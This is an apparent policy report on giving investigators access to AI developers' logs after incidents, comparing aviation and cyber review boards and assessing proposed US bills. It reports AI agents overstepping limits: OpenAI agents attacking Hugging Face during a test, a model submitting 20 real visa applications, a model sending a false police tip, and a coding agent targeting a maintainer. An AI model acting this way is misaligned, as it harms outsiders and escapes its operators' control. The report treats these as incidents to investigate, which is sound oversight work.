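| CSRB, Microsoft | No | 292 | 292 |
| METR and Redwood, OpenAI agents | No | 44 | 44, or 28 from the agreement |

The OpenAI investigation produced a final report by far the fastest, but it was also the narrowest. The NTSB investigated Boeing's manufacturing and staff training, the FAA's oversight and the design of oxygen masks. It is probably fairer to compare the OpenAI investigation with the NTSB's preliminary report, which took 32 days and came out on 6 February 2024. That report already stated that the four bolts appeared to have been missing when the aircraft left the factory.

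That preliminary report is perhaps the most useful precedent for AI. Within about a month, the NTSB told the public what had probably failed, and then it took much longer to explain why. METR has suggested something similar for AI incidents. An investigator can give both a quick answer and a thorough one if it can keep working on the evidence after its first report.

The totals also combine the time investigators spend waiting for data with the time they spend understanding it. Legal power mainly shortens the wait, and only if the holder complies or a court acts quickly.

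In the Boeing case, the second kind seems to have mattered more. By the time the NTSB held a public hearing on 6 August 2024, it had the plug and the surviving records and had conducted many of the interviews. It completed its report 322 days after the hearing, and those days made up about 60% of the total time. Some of that period may have gone into further fact-finding, but much of it must have gone into analysis, drafting and review. A stronger subpoena power would have done little to shorten that period.

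Deepwater Horizon is the clearest example of delay in getting evidence, because nearly four years passed between the first subpoenas and the appeal ruling. Even after the ruling, the Chemical Safety Board needed another 19 months to finish. The Cyber Safety Review Board published its review of the Microsoft intrusion 235 days after announcing it. Much of the uncertainty in that review was about logs that no longer existed, so neither faster access nor more analysis could have removed it.

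The investigators at OpenAI had to wait for better datasets and then had only a few days to read them. If they'd had the right to search the logs and more time on site, they might have published later but left fewer questions open.

These five investigations suggest that an investigator with legal power can publish early findings quickly when the company accepts its authority, but can be delayed for years when the company doesn't. Five investigations of very different events are far too few to show whether compulsion makes inquiries slower. None of them shows what would have happened if an investigator who could compel evidence had been unable to, or the reverse.

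### How AI incidents differ

Flight recorders are an imperfect model for AI logs because AI developers have much more control over their records than airlines do. Federal rules set minimum requirements for what a flight recorder must capture and how much it must hold, and the NTSB can take the device after an accident. An AI developer usually designs its own logs, decides how long to keep them and stores them on its own servers. These logs are more like Boeing's factory records, which the company kept for its own purposes and which turned out to have gaps. A right to collect logs is of little use to investigators if the developer can decide what the logs leave out.

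AI evidence is much easier to share than the wreckage from a crash. There is only one set of wreckage, and a careless test can destroy it, which helps explain why the NTSB has the exclusive right to decide who tests what. A developer can copy its logs on the first day, give investigators the copy and continue its own inquiry. Several teams can read the same transcripts at once and check one another's conclusions. The developer would have good reason to worry about where the copies went, since they could contain users' personal data, working passwords or instructions for repeating the attack. OpenAI dealt with this by letting investigators read the logs only in its offices.

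Investigators may also have less time, because the model that caused an incident may still be in use. The FAA ordered inspections of similar Boeing aircraft the day after the door plug came off, and inspectors could find which ones had loose or missing bolts. But if a model's fault comes from training, every copy has it, and customers may be running thousands of copies while investigators are still asking for data. A final report after 536 days could well arrive after the developer has replaced the model, perhaps with one trained in much the same way.

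In one respect, AI incidents are easier to study than aircraft accidents. The NTSB was lucky that the aircraft had a second, undamaged plug to test. An AI investigator can test an exact copy of the model that failed, as many times as the budget allows, as long as the developer has kept the model and lets the investigator run it.

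## Can an analysis body rely on another authority to collect the data?

If an analysis body has no power over developers, a regulator or national authority that does could collect their records and pass them on. Governments wouldn't have to give a new body legal powers, but investigators would depend on what the authority chose to pass on, as well as on the developer's choices.

### From developer to authority to analyst

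An international analyst who relied on California and EU authorities for data on the Hugging Face attack could have ended up with nothing, while METR and Redwood got over a thousand transcripts directly from OpenAI. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, notes that California officials said the attack fell below the state's threshold for a mandatory report. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share lessons across the industry.

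The table below follows an imaginary incident that does get all the way to an international analyst.

| Step | What the analyst may lose | What the analyst may gain |
|---|---|---|
| The developer notices the incident and searches its logs | Records that expired before anyone noticed, and records that the search misses | Material sorted by people who know the system |
| The developer reports to a national authority | Most of the transcripts, if the law requires only a summary | Legal penalties for false or missing information, in some countries |
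| The authority sends the report to the analyst | Trade secrets, personal data and anything else the authority can't lawfully share | Protection for the people who reported, and reports from other developers to compare |
| The analyst asks a follow-up question | Weeks of waiting for the answer | One request to the developer in place of many |

Much of the delay can come before the first report. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that in the Philadelphia case, the model sent its false tip in July, but Anthropic didn't detect it until late September and told the police in early October. A rule requiring authorities to forward reports quickly would not have shortened the two months before Anthropic detected the tip.

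Going through another authority would add the most time to follow-up questions. If each handover takes two weeks, a question takes four weeks to get from the analyst through the authority to the developer, and the answer takes another four to come back. This eight-week exchange would take twice as long as METR and Redwood's entire investigation.

Summaries can also preserve mistakes. An authority summarising OpenAI's earlier transcripts could easily have misread the name "PHASEONE", as Wijk and colleagues did at first, and an analyst who saw only the summary could not have discovered the error.

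The main practical benefit of a shared collector is that a developer deals with fewer investigators. The Future Society's *Research and insights* reports that thirty countries and the EU have endorsed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. If each investigated the same incident, the developer could receive 31 requests for the same logs. With a shared collector, the developer's engineers would answer once, and fewer copies of the transcripts would circulate.

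An analysis body that relied on another authority to collect the data would depend less on the developer but more on a government. That government may want to protect its own AI industry, or it may have run the test that went wrong, as the UK's AI Security Institute had. It may also just relay what the company says, as the US Super Intelligence Force did in its statement on the Anthropic incidents.

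### How NASA collects reports for the aviation regulator

In aviation, one agency collects safety reports for another. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so pilots have a reason not to tell it about their mistakes. Since 1976 they have been able to report them to NASA, which runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA as a neutral third party.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send NASA confidential reports of things that went wrong or nearly did. NASA's analysts read them and sometimes phone the reporter to clarify a point. They then remove names and other identifying details before adding the reports to a database that the FAA and the public can search.

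NASA cannot punish anyone who reports, and federal rules bar the FAA from using the reports for enforcement, except in cases involving accidents or crimes, which the system doesn't cover. Pilots also have an incentive to report, because those who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty even if the FAA learns of it some other way.

The reports can't show how common a problem is, because nobody knows what share of events people report. If pilots made 1,000 altitude errors one year and reported 10% of them, then made 800 the next year and reported 20%, the database would show an increase from 100 reports to 160, even though errors fell by a fifth.

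These reports also rarely establish the full cause of an event. A report usually contains one person's recollection, which NASA doesn't routinely check against flight data, and once the analysts have removed the reporter's identity, nobody can ask follow-up questions. A hundred such reports might still be useful for showing that crews keep misreading the same chart. To investigate accidents, though, aviation relies on the NTSB, which can take the flight recorders and read them itself.

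*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a similar system for AI. The voluntary hub would probably be at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets standards but doesn't enforce rules. Contributors could reveal their identity only to the hub's staff, who could follow up credible reports of threats. Companies that let others see a redacted version of their reports would get better access to the hub's data. The paper put the cost at $10–25 million a year.

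The United States took a step in this direction in October 2026. NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices that include channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the agencies, Hoefer writes. The reporting covers cases in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction and compromises its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected.

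One likely example comes from Anthropic's tests. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but the copy failed to load. The model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them.

If developers follow the new practices, they will preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs and carry out root-cause analyses, so good records should exist even when the report to the government is short. But Hoefer shares McGregor's worry that candid reports could be used against the companies that write them. GovAI recommends trying "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage companies to report early and candidly.

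Removing identities would be harder for AI than for aviation, because there are many pilots but only a few frontier developers, and a reader might recognise a developer from the model's behaviour or the design of the test. Removing enough detail to hide the company could also remove the model version and dates that an analyst needs. The collector could more realistically hide the identity of the engineer who reported the problem.

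### What analysts can learn from news reports

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor avoid most of these confidentiality problems because they draw mainly on media reports. But Croxton and colleagues think publicly reported incidents are probably a small fraction of the total, and that the two databases are better suited to public accountability than to government analysis.

Their counts are also easy to misread. *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards* (Wray, 2026) cites figures from Stanford's AI Index showing that documented incidents rose 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. If AI use doubled over the same period, documented incidents per use would have fallen by about 22%. More press interest could also have raised the count without any change in how AI systems behaved.

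Marko Grobelnik, Slovenia's digital champion at the European Commission, sees the lack of causal analysis as a major gap in current monitoring. "At this moment, we don’t have any notion of causality," he said, as quoted in Business Standard's *Global coordination, clear standards key as AI scales* (2026). He also noted that incidents spike before elections. An analyst would need more than a count of incidents to tell whether people were making more deepfakes then or journalists were looking harder for them.

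Large collections of incidents can still answer some questions. For *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) had two language models from different companies classify some 1,400 incidents of AI harm. He found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained. Outsiders can often see whether somebody switched a system off. They will usually find it harder to tell whether the operator lacked the technical means to do so, which Perez identified as the main obstacle to stopping agents.

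McGregor wanted companies and governments to add their own data to a shared network of incident records. Eight years after he began, he writes that the network hasn't developed as he hoped. He advises governments to start with AI security incidents, because governments already have ways to share data on software vulnerabilities and would face less political resistance. A collector that followed this advice would be well prepared to handle another Hugging Face attack, but it would at first miss many harms from chatbots.

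### Which incidents would reach an international analyst?

An international analysis body can ask for records only after someone tells it about the incident. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) develops eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response. They include whether AI was a cause, whether other incidents share the same root cause, how severe the harm was and whether it could spread across borders.

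The researchers applied the criteria to ten cases. Five needed international coordination, two needed an alert to other countries, and three needed no international response. Ten cases are too few to represent every kind of AI risk, and the researchers acknowledge that other assessors might have classified some cases differently.

Gomez and colleagues mainly find that such criteria work only if the person applying them has the right data. For example, a developer may discover that someone has stolen a model's weights but be unable to see what the thief does with them. Under California's SB 53, the theft becomes reportable only after it has led to death, injury or property damage. Gomez and colleagues would instead escalate some dangers immediately, including the theft of weights, help with weapons of mass destruction and a developer's loss of control over its model.

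In two of their cases, an investigation could have failed before it began. In one, an AI coding agent researched and publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model it ran on, so an analyst wouldn't have known which developer to approach, or in which country. GovAI recommends more reliable ways to trace agents, which would help here.

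The other case was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin. Nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, and under the criteria the case needed no international response. Records of any conversations the suspects had with a chatbot might have shown whether AI was involved, but an international body would have had no reason to request them.

Some harms are serious only in combination. At the peak of the Grok deepfake incident, users were creating about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour with xAI's chatbot. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a single image might score two or three on their five-point severity scale, while the whole set would score four or five. If the collecting authority forwarded only incidents that were severe on their own, the analysis body would miss such patterns.

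The same problem can arise across companies. An authority with reports from both Anthropic and OpenAI could have spotted Irregular's mistake with internet access sooner than either company alone. Gomez and Machado argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that finding such patterns requires shared definitions, compatible data formats and data-sharing agreements. Even these measures wouldn't always be enough. Intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered a cluster of Russian influence campaigns that had produced no signal in any developer's systems.

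### Collectors with different laws

An international body can compel evidence only if states give it that power. Otherwise, it would have to rely on what national collectors can obtain and share. For the same incident, the EU's AI Office might have copies of internal records, California might have a short summary, and the UK might have whatever the developer had agreed to provide. Because the law limits what the AI Office and some American states can share, the international body could know that a useful record exists but have no right to read it.

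In a May 2026 report on cross-border incidents, The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, called existing mechanisms for sharing information about these risks and responding to them "inadequate for effective governance" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure*). It proposed infrastructure spread across countries, with six pillars, so that governments, international bodies and frontier developers can detect, prepare for and respond to incidents together. In October it added that governments need to be able to detect and respond to incidents at home, and need dedicated channels for warning other countries.

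Building national capacity is harder than setting up a channel between governments. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes response capacity as "on paper only" and the means of enforcement as largely absent. A channel between two governments is of little use to an investigator if neither has the logs.

The World Health Organization can't order a hospital to hand over its records, but under the International Health Regulations, states must notify it of every case of certain diseases, such as smallpox. It can also ask a state to verify an unofficial report, and the state must give an initial reply within 24 hours. A body that analyzes AI incidents could have similar rights without any power over developers, but it would depend on states to obey the rules and investigate properly.

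### When relayed data would be good enough

Analysts need reports in an agreed format to compare them. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the OECD released a common reporting framework in early 2025, meant to support both mandatory and voluntary reports. A form can make incidents easier to sort, but a "cause" field would contain only the reporter's opinion. For causal analysis, the form should also list which logs exist, who holds them and when they are due for deletion.

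Authorities need deadlines for passing on data, as developers do for reporting. The AI Office will have 30 days to answer some national authorities' requests, which would be too long for logs that a developer deletes after a month. It would be safer to order the developer to keep its logs as soon as the first report arrives, and decide later what to share.

The analyst also needs a right to ask follow-up questions. NASA's analysts can question a reporter only before they remove the reporter's identity. An authority collecting AI incident data could keep the identity in a separate, protected file and forward questions without telling the analyst who was answering. For technical questions about a dataset, letting the analyst speak directly to the developer's engineers would usually be quicker.

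Finally, the analyst needs a right to see the original records, at the collector's offices if necessary, so that it can check a summary against the transcripts. This works only if the collector has obtained the transcripts from the developer and the law governing the collector allows an outsider to read them.

Even a good tip may be of limited use to an analysis body that has no power over the company. The California DMV could act on another agency's tip about the Cruise crash because it could ask Cruise directly for the longer video, and Cruise needed the DMV's permission to operate driverless cars.

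## What powers do current proposals offer, and what would they cost?

The California DMV had direct power over Cruise, but no American body devoted to explaining AI incidents has similar power over developers. Several proposals would change that. Senator Ed Markey introduced his Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September 2026. In November, Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a board to review major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from July, is a broader bill on the oversight of frontier models. The AI Kill Switch Act, also from July, mainly concerns shutting down dangerous systems but includes rules on incident records.

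Two other proposals aren't bills. Arnold and Llerena want a federal investigator, and Alejandro Ortega's *A Proposal for an Incident Regime That Tracks and Counters Threats to National Security Posed by AI Systems* (March 2025) sets out a three-phase regime. In the table, "unclear" means that published accounts of a proposal don't settle the point.

| Proposal | Trigger | Power over records | Preservation duty | Confidentiality | Who analyses | Status in December 2026 |
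|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markey's board | Major cyber incidents and near misses | Subpoenas for evidence and witnesses | Unclear | Anonymised near-miss reports; otherwise unclear | The board and its technical staff | Introduced in September |
| ROOT CAUSE Act | Major cyber incidents that a majority of the board votes to review | Unclear | Unclear | Rules to protect sensitive material | A board inside the cybersecurity agency CISA | Introduced in November |
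| FRONTIER Act | Critical safety incidents, including loss of control of a model | Short reports; at the largest developers, a licensed verifier can see unredacted records | Assessment reports and supporting materials, for five years | Redactions, and an exemption from freedom-of-information requests | A private verifier that the developer hires | In committee; revision outlined in November |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Covered incidents outside structured testing | Reports within 15 days | Forensic records, including model weights | Unclear | Unclear; reports go to the Department of Homeland Security | In committee |
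| Arnold and Llerena | Serious AI incidents that meet clear triggers | Power to compel documents and testimony | Implied by their model, the NTSB | Protection in law for some information | A federal body, with outside experts | No bill |
| Ortega | Incidents with deployed systems that threaten national security | Mainly notification | Unclear | Unclear | Developers and a government agency | No bill |

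The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to start again.

### Which proposals reach the raw logs?

Markey's bill would give investigators the clearest right to raw logs. ExecutiveGov reports that the bill's proposed board could subpoena the information and evidence it needs, and *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) adds that it could subpoena witnesses. Transcripts are plainly evidence, so a developer could hardly refuse to produce them on the grounds that it had already sent a summary. However, the developer would normally still search its own records to find them.

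The bill covers cybersecurity, so the board would have no obvious reason to investigate a false police tip or a chatbot that flatters its users. It is also unclear which cyberattacks the board could investigate. According to Johnson, it would review hacks that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, which might exclude the attack on Hugging Face. ExecutiveGov describes a wider remit that includes other non-federal systems, with priority for critical infrastructure. Transocean's lawyers spent years on a similar ambiguity, so it would be better for Congress to define the board's remit in the bill.

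It is unclear whether the ROOT CAUSE Act would give its proposed board subpoena power. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* mentions rules on access to information but no power to compel it. If the board had to rely on cooperation, it would be much like the Cyber Safety Review Board, except that Congress would have created it and a department couldn't abolish it by memo.

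The FRONTIER Act has a wider reporting trigger than the state laws, because a developer would have to report any "loss of control" of a frontier model, even if it caused no injury or financial loss. The report would be due within 72 hours of the developer learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. OpenAI had identified its own models as the attackers by 21 July, so it would have had to report by 24 July at the latest. The bill does not define "loss of control", so OpenAI could have disputed whether earlier signs, such as the message board that one of its teams saw in May, already qualified.

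The report itself would tell an investigator little. It must give the date, explain why the event counts as a critical safety incident, and state whether the developer was using the model internally. Regulations could require more. The FRONTIER Act provides another route to the records, though only at the largest developers:

1. After a critical safety incident, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, can order an extra assessment.
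2. An independent verification organisation, which is a private body with a government licence, gets the unredacted records, staff and systems it reasonably needs.
3. The developer and the verifier keep the assessment report and supporting materials for at least five years.
4. The Under Secretary or the Attorney General can ask for both, unredacted.

The verifier's access to "systems" could allow more than a subpoena would, perhaps even running the model. But its job is to judge whether the developer controls catastrophic risks adequately, and it could do that without learning why a particular agent broke into a server. Transcripts that the verifier never opened would probably not count as supporting materials, so the government couldn't get them this way. The developer also hires the verifier, as the plants in Gujarat hired their auditors, although the licensing rules must cover conflicts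 of interest.

This route would be open only to developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would face penalties of up to $1 million a day for refusing access, about a fifth of daily revenue for the smallest company in the group. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the Commerce Department would have until about July to write the licensing rules, and developers would have up to a year from the first licence to hire a verifier.

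The AI Kill Switch Act would create a useful duty to preserve records, but the duty would not apply to most known incidents. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) describes a duty to keep forensic records, including model weights. With the weights, investigators could rerun a model long after its developer had withdrawn it. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill excludes incidents in structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The Hugging Face attack, which prompted the bill, began in a test and ran mostly on an unreleased model.

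Arnold and Llerena propose the fullest powers. According to Common Dreams, they want investigators to have the authority and staff to examine documents, testimony and the systems involved. They would limit each investigation to the incident and give one agency priority, so that developers don't face several inquiries at once.

Ortega's regime would give the government less evidence after an incident but more before one. Developers would write a "national security case" before deploying a frontier system, notify an agency of incidents, and then work with the agency to change their security and safety procedures. Ortega designed the regime for deployed systems, so it would also miss many failures in testing.

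Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee leaders are promising investigations of AI companies. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) notes the Republican complaint that the government isn't enforcing laws it already has. The new majority helps Markey's bill, but President Trump would still have to sign it, or Congress would have to override his veto.

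### Trade secrets and model security

Developers have good reason to worry about handing over logs. A transcript may show how a company builds its test environments or how a model reasons, and a full investigation would also cover training methods. Each copy held outside the company also creates another opportunity for theft.

American law protects trade secrets even from the government. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the pesticide maker Monsanto challenged a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency use and disclose its test data. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets could be property under the Constitution, so the government might owe compensation if it disclosed data it had promised to keep secret. It owed nothing for data that Monsanto submitted after the law made clear that disclosure was possible. Congress could therefore reduce the risk of owing compensation by stating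 from the start what an AI investigator may publish. But a court might be more sympathetic to a developer forced to hand over data under subpoena than to Monsanto, which chose to submit its data so that it could sell pesticides.

Investigators can avoid many of these problems by reading the most sensitive records on the developer's premises, as METR and Redwood did. The FRONTIER Act would let developers require on-site review for ordinary annual audits and forbid auditors to copy material or take notes. An incident investigator could hardly work without taking notes. The bill's terms for licensed verifiers suit an investigation better. Security rules must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored", and the verifier's report must describe any serious limits on its access.

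Access could also depend on how sensitive a record is. Investigators might take away a list of all runs with their times and model versions, read full transcripts in a secure room, and test the model without copying its weights. The list is most useful at the start, because investigators can use it to identify runs they haven't yet seen.

When investigators use a reading room, the developer may be able to see which files they open and so guess their conclusions. To prevent this, an AI access law could borrow the EU rule that lets the Commission order a company to switch off such monitoring.

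Someone other than the developer should make the final decision on redactions. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials and participating state attorneys general could challenge an overbroad redaction in a verifier's report, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide. That is slower than the NTSB's ten days' notice, but either rule would have given METR and Redwood a way to appeal.

### Private conversations in the logs

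The privacy objection is much stronger for some incidents than others. In a cybersecurity test like ExploitGym, the user is usually another part of the developer's system, so there may be no customer conversations to protect. But if a chatbot has encouraged someone to harm themselves, the conversation is both the main evidence and highly private.

*The New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against OpenAI shows how broad a demand for logs can become when nobody limits it early. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted themselves. The duty to keep new logs ended that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, despite the company's objection that 99.99% of them, all but about 2,000, had nothing to do with the case.

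An incident investigator can usually start with a much narrower set of records, such as those from one account, one agent or a few days. The investigator could first search for technical details, like a web address or a tool error, and open only the conversations that match. Replacing names and account numbers with codes would protect users while letting investigators see that two messages came from the same person.

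However, removing personal details can destroy evidence. If an agent obeyed an instruction hidden in an email, investigators need the email as the agent received it. They could read the original in the secure room and leave with only a redacted copy. A preservation order is less intrusive than access because the developer must keep the data but nobody has to read it. It still exposes people to some risk, since a hacker could steal the stored data, so the order should cover a particular incident and have an end date.

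Data-protection law would affect what developers can give investigators. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for their purpose, but it lets a company process data to comply with a legal obligation under EU or member-state law. Article 48 restricts the recognition of demands from non-EU authorities that aren't based on an international agreement, so an American subpoena might not justify sending European users' conversations to the United States. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act limits when some online services can give the government the contents of users' messages. Courts haven't fully settled how the Act applies to conversations with a chatbot. A new law should settle this, perhaps by requiring a judge's approval before investigators read conversations that can be linked to a user.

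### A chance to object before complying

The US Constitution allows Congress to give an investigator a right to logs, but it limits how the right can work. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, a city rule that required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand. An owner who refused could go to jail for up to six months. The Court ruled against the city because owners couldn't have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced punishment.

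A subpoena like the one in Markey's bill can meet this requirement if the company can challenge it before any penalty applies. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the agency can demand information without suspecting a crime, as long as it has authority to investigate, the demand is reasonably definite and the information is relevant. An order for every ExploitGym transcript from two particular weeks would probably pass, but one for everything OpenAI holds on agent safety might not.

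Surprise inspections like those the EU allows would be riskier. American courts permit some warrantless inspections in closely regulated industries, but in *Patel* the Supreme Court noted that it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. Frontier AI developers face much less regulation than any of those, so a law that relied on this exception would be open to challenge.

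A hearing takes time, and a company's logs might be deleted before it ends. The Court addressed a similar problem in *Patel* by allowing police to guard a hotel's register until the hearing if they reasonably suspected the owner would tamper with it. For AI, Congress could require developers to preserve the relevant records as soon as they receive a subpoena, even if they object to handing them over. It could also set a short deadline for objections and require developers to produce the undisputed records in the meantime. These rules wouldn't prevent a long appeal like Transocean's, but they would preserve the evidence while the appeal continued.

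A right to existing logs may be easier to defend in court than a duty to write reports. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked, on free-speech grounds, parts of a California law that made social media companies explain how they defined and moderated content such as hate speech. A developer might similarly object to having to state whether it thinks its model is dangerous. It would be harder for the developer to argue that handing over machine-made logs forces it to express an opinion.

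An individual engineer can refuse to answer questions that might expose them to prosecution, although a company can't withhold its records by claiming a right against self-incrimination. Prosecution is a real risk when an AI agent has broken into someone else's computers. Congress could let investigators offer immunity for what a witness says, but this would make any later criminal case somewhat harder to bring.

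### Would companies record and report less?

Developers could respond to a right of access by creating less evidence. They might shorten their logs, put lawyers in charge of inquiries or interpret their reporting duties narrowly. The best evidence for this worry comes from cybersecurity. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to data breaches, including lawyers, insurers and forensic investigators. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to write down recommendations and restricted who inside the victim company could see the findings. The lawyers feared that a court would order the company to hand the documents to people suing it.

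The companies in that study therefore learned less from their own breaches. But the lawyers were mainly responding to the threat of private lawsuits, and most of the documents they worried about were analyses written after the breaches. An AI developer needs transcripts to debug and monitor its agents, so not keeping them would make that work much harder. It could more easily avoid writing down opinions about what caused an incident. A right to raw logs might therefore be more robust than a right to internal reports, since investigators could do the analysis themselves.

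Denmark provides some evidence that a legal duty to report can increase reporting, rather than make people secretive, if it comes with protection for those who report. Until 2001, Danish air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports a year of incidents in which they might have been at fault. A new law then made reporting compulsory, kept the reports confidential and protected controllers from punishment for most of what they reported, though not for failing to report. The Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) records more than 900 reports in the first year. The law changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much the compulsion contributed, and individual controllers have different incentives from companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

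People called for subpoena power in cybersecurity investigations before the AI incidents of 2026. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told senators that a subpoena would be useful in complex investigations where companies had a "profit motive to protect" information (Washington Times, 2024). DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) warned that a board without subpoena power would struggle with companies that refused to cooperate. Neither offered evidence about how subpoenas affect companies' candour, but a power used only when a company refuses need not damage relations with companies that cooperate willingly.

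Markey's bill has some of the necessary protection. The board would assign no fault or liability, and companies and individuals could report near misses anonymously. Congress could add a rule like the NTSB's, which keeps the agency's conclusions out of damages suits. The law would also need to set a minimum for what developers record, to discourage them from logging less. It should leave the original logs available to courts and regulators, since otherwise a developer could shield damaging evidence from them by giving it to the investigator first.

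### What developers have supported

Developers have supported some legal duties, mostly to publish or report. In *Anthropic is endorsing SB 53* (2025), Anthropic backed California's law, including its 15-day deadline for incident reports. It argued that without such rules, companies could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. The same argument applies to opening logs after an incident. A company that does so voluntarily may suffer bad publicity that a more secretive competitor avoids, and requiring every developer to open its logs would reduce that disadvantage.

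OpenAI was more concerned about overlapping rules. In an August 2025 letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, it suggested that the state treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. Anthropic also said it preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state laws. Arnold and Llerena's idea of one lead agency would address much of this concern, since engineers would have to explain each dataset only once.

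Neither document supports letting an outside body compel raw logs. Both companies wrote them before their agents' attacks became public, and both have since invited investigators in. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it was in 2025, but the companies negotiated the terms of that access, and a subpoena would take away much of their control over it.

### Enough people and computing power to read the logs

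A right to obtain long transcripts helps an agency only if it has the staff to read them. CISA, which would house the ROOT CAUSE board, has recently lost many of its staff, around 1,000 according to Starks (2026) in *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*. The House Republicans' package includes a partial remedy, a companion bill called the BRIDGE AI Act. Under that bill, CISA would pilot a programme to recruit specialists from companies, universities and national laboratories, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Senate appropriators also want more money and protection for the agency's staffing.

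The FRONTIER Act would create an office from scratch, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* predicts that the office would be "unprepared" and "underpowered". The office could charge large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of registering them. It would depend on private verifiers for technical work, which would save public money but leave the government with few people able to judge the verifiers' work.

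Computing costs alone could be large. METR and Redwood used roughly $67,000 worth of OpenAI's models a day. At that rate, 30 days of analysis would cost about $2 million, and ten such investigations a year would cost about $20 million, excluding staff pay. Prices may fall, and few incidents will produce as much text as the Hugging Face incident did.

Outside experts could help, as Arnold and Llerena suggest, but few have no ties to developers. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants the government to test powerful models before release, argues that outside testing groups also lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government testing. An annual levy on large developers could pay for permanent staff and computing power without leaving the investigative body dependent on any one company's goodwill. Congress would have to set the levy in law so that companies couldn't reduce it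 after an unwelcome report.

### Political control and industry influence

A body that can demand an AI company's internal records could become a political weapon. On election night in November, someone on X suggested "televised trials" of technology executives. According to Lau and colleagues, Markey replied that Democrats would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". Developers' lawyers will remember the remark, even though he was joking about Congress and not about his proposed board.

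His bill contains some protection against partisan use. The president would appoint the board's five members and the Senate would confirm them for five-year terms, with no more than three from one party. A president might still be able to dismiss members whose findings were unwelcome before their terms ended, because a Supreme Court decision in June 2026 ended removal protections for agency officials. Creating the board by statute would help, though, because even a president who dismissed every member couldn't abolish it without Congress.

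Political pressure can also prevent an investigation. The ROOT CAUSE Act would require a majority vote to open one, which guards against speculative investigations but lets a majority protect a favoured company. The bill's published selection criteria would make such favouritism more embarrassing but would not prevent it. Congress could require investigations of the most serious incidents and leave the vote for the rest. The board could also publish its reasons whenever it declined a case.

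Narrow triggers protect developers from open-ended inquiries, but a narrow scope can keep investigators from finding the cause. A law that limited investigators to the days of the Hugging Face attack would have repeated one of the main faults in OpenAI's agreement. A better rule would let them examine any record that bears on the cause of the incident, whatever its date, and require a new decision before they opened an unrelated case.

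The industry could gain too much influence over an AI board even without political interference. Most people who can interpret an agent's transcripts have worked for a developer or hope to. DFRLab pointed out that members of the Cyber Safety Review Board served part-time and kept their other jobs, while the NTSB's members are full-time. An AI board could bar its members from holding shares in developers and from joining one soon after they leave. Strict rules would make recruitment harder, though, because developers pay so well.

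DFRLab also wanted to require government agencies to respond to the board's recommendations, as happens with the NTSB. If an AI board published its factual findings, any dissenting opinions and each agency's response, outsiders could see whether the board had been lenient with a company or the government had ignored its advice.
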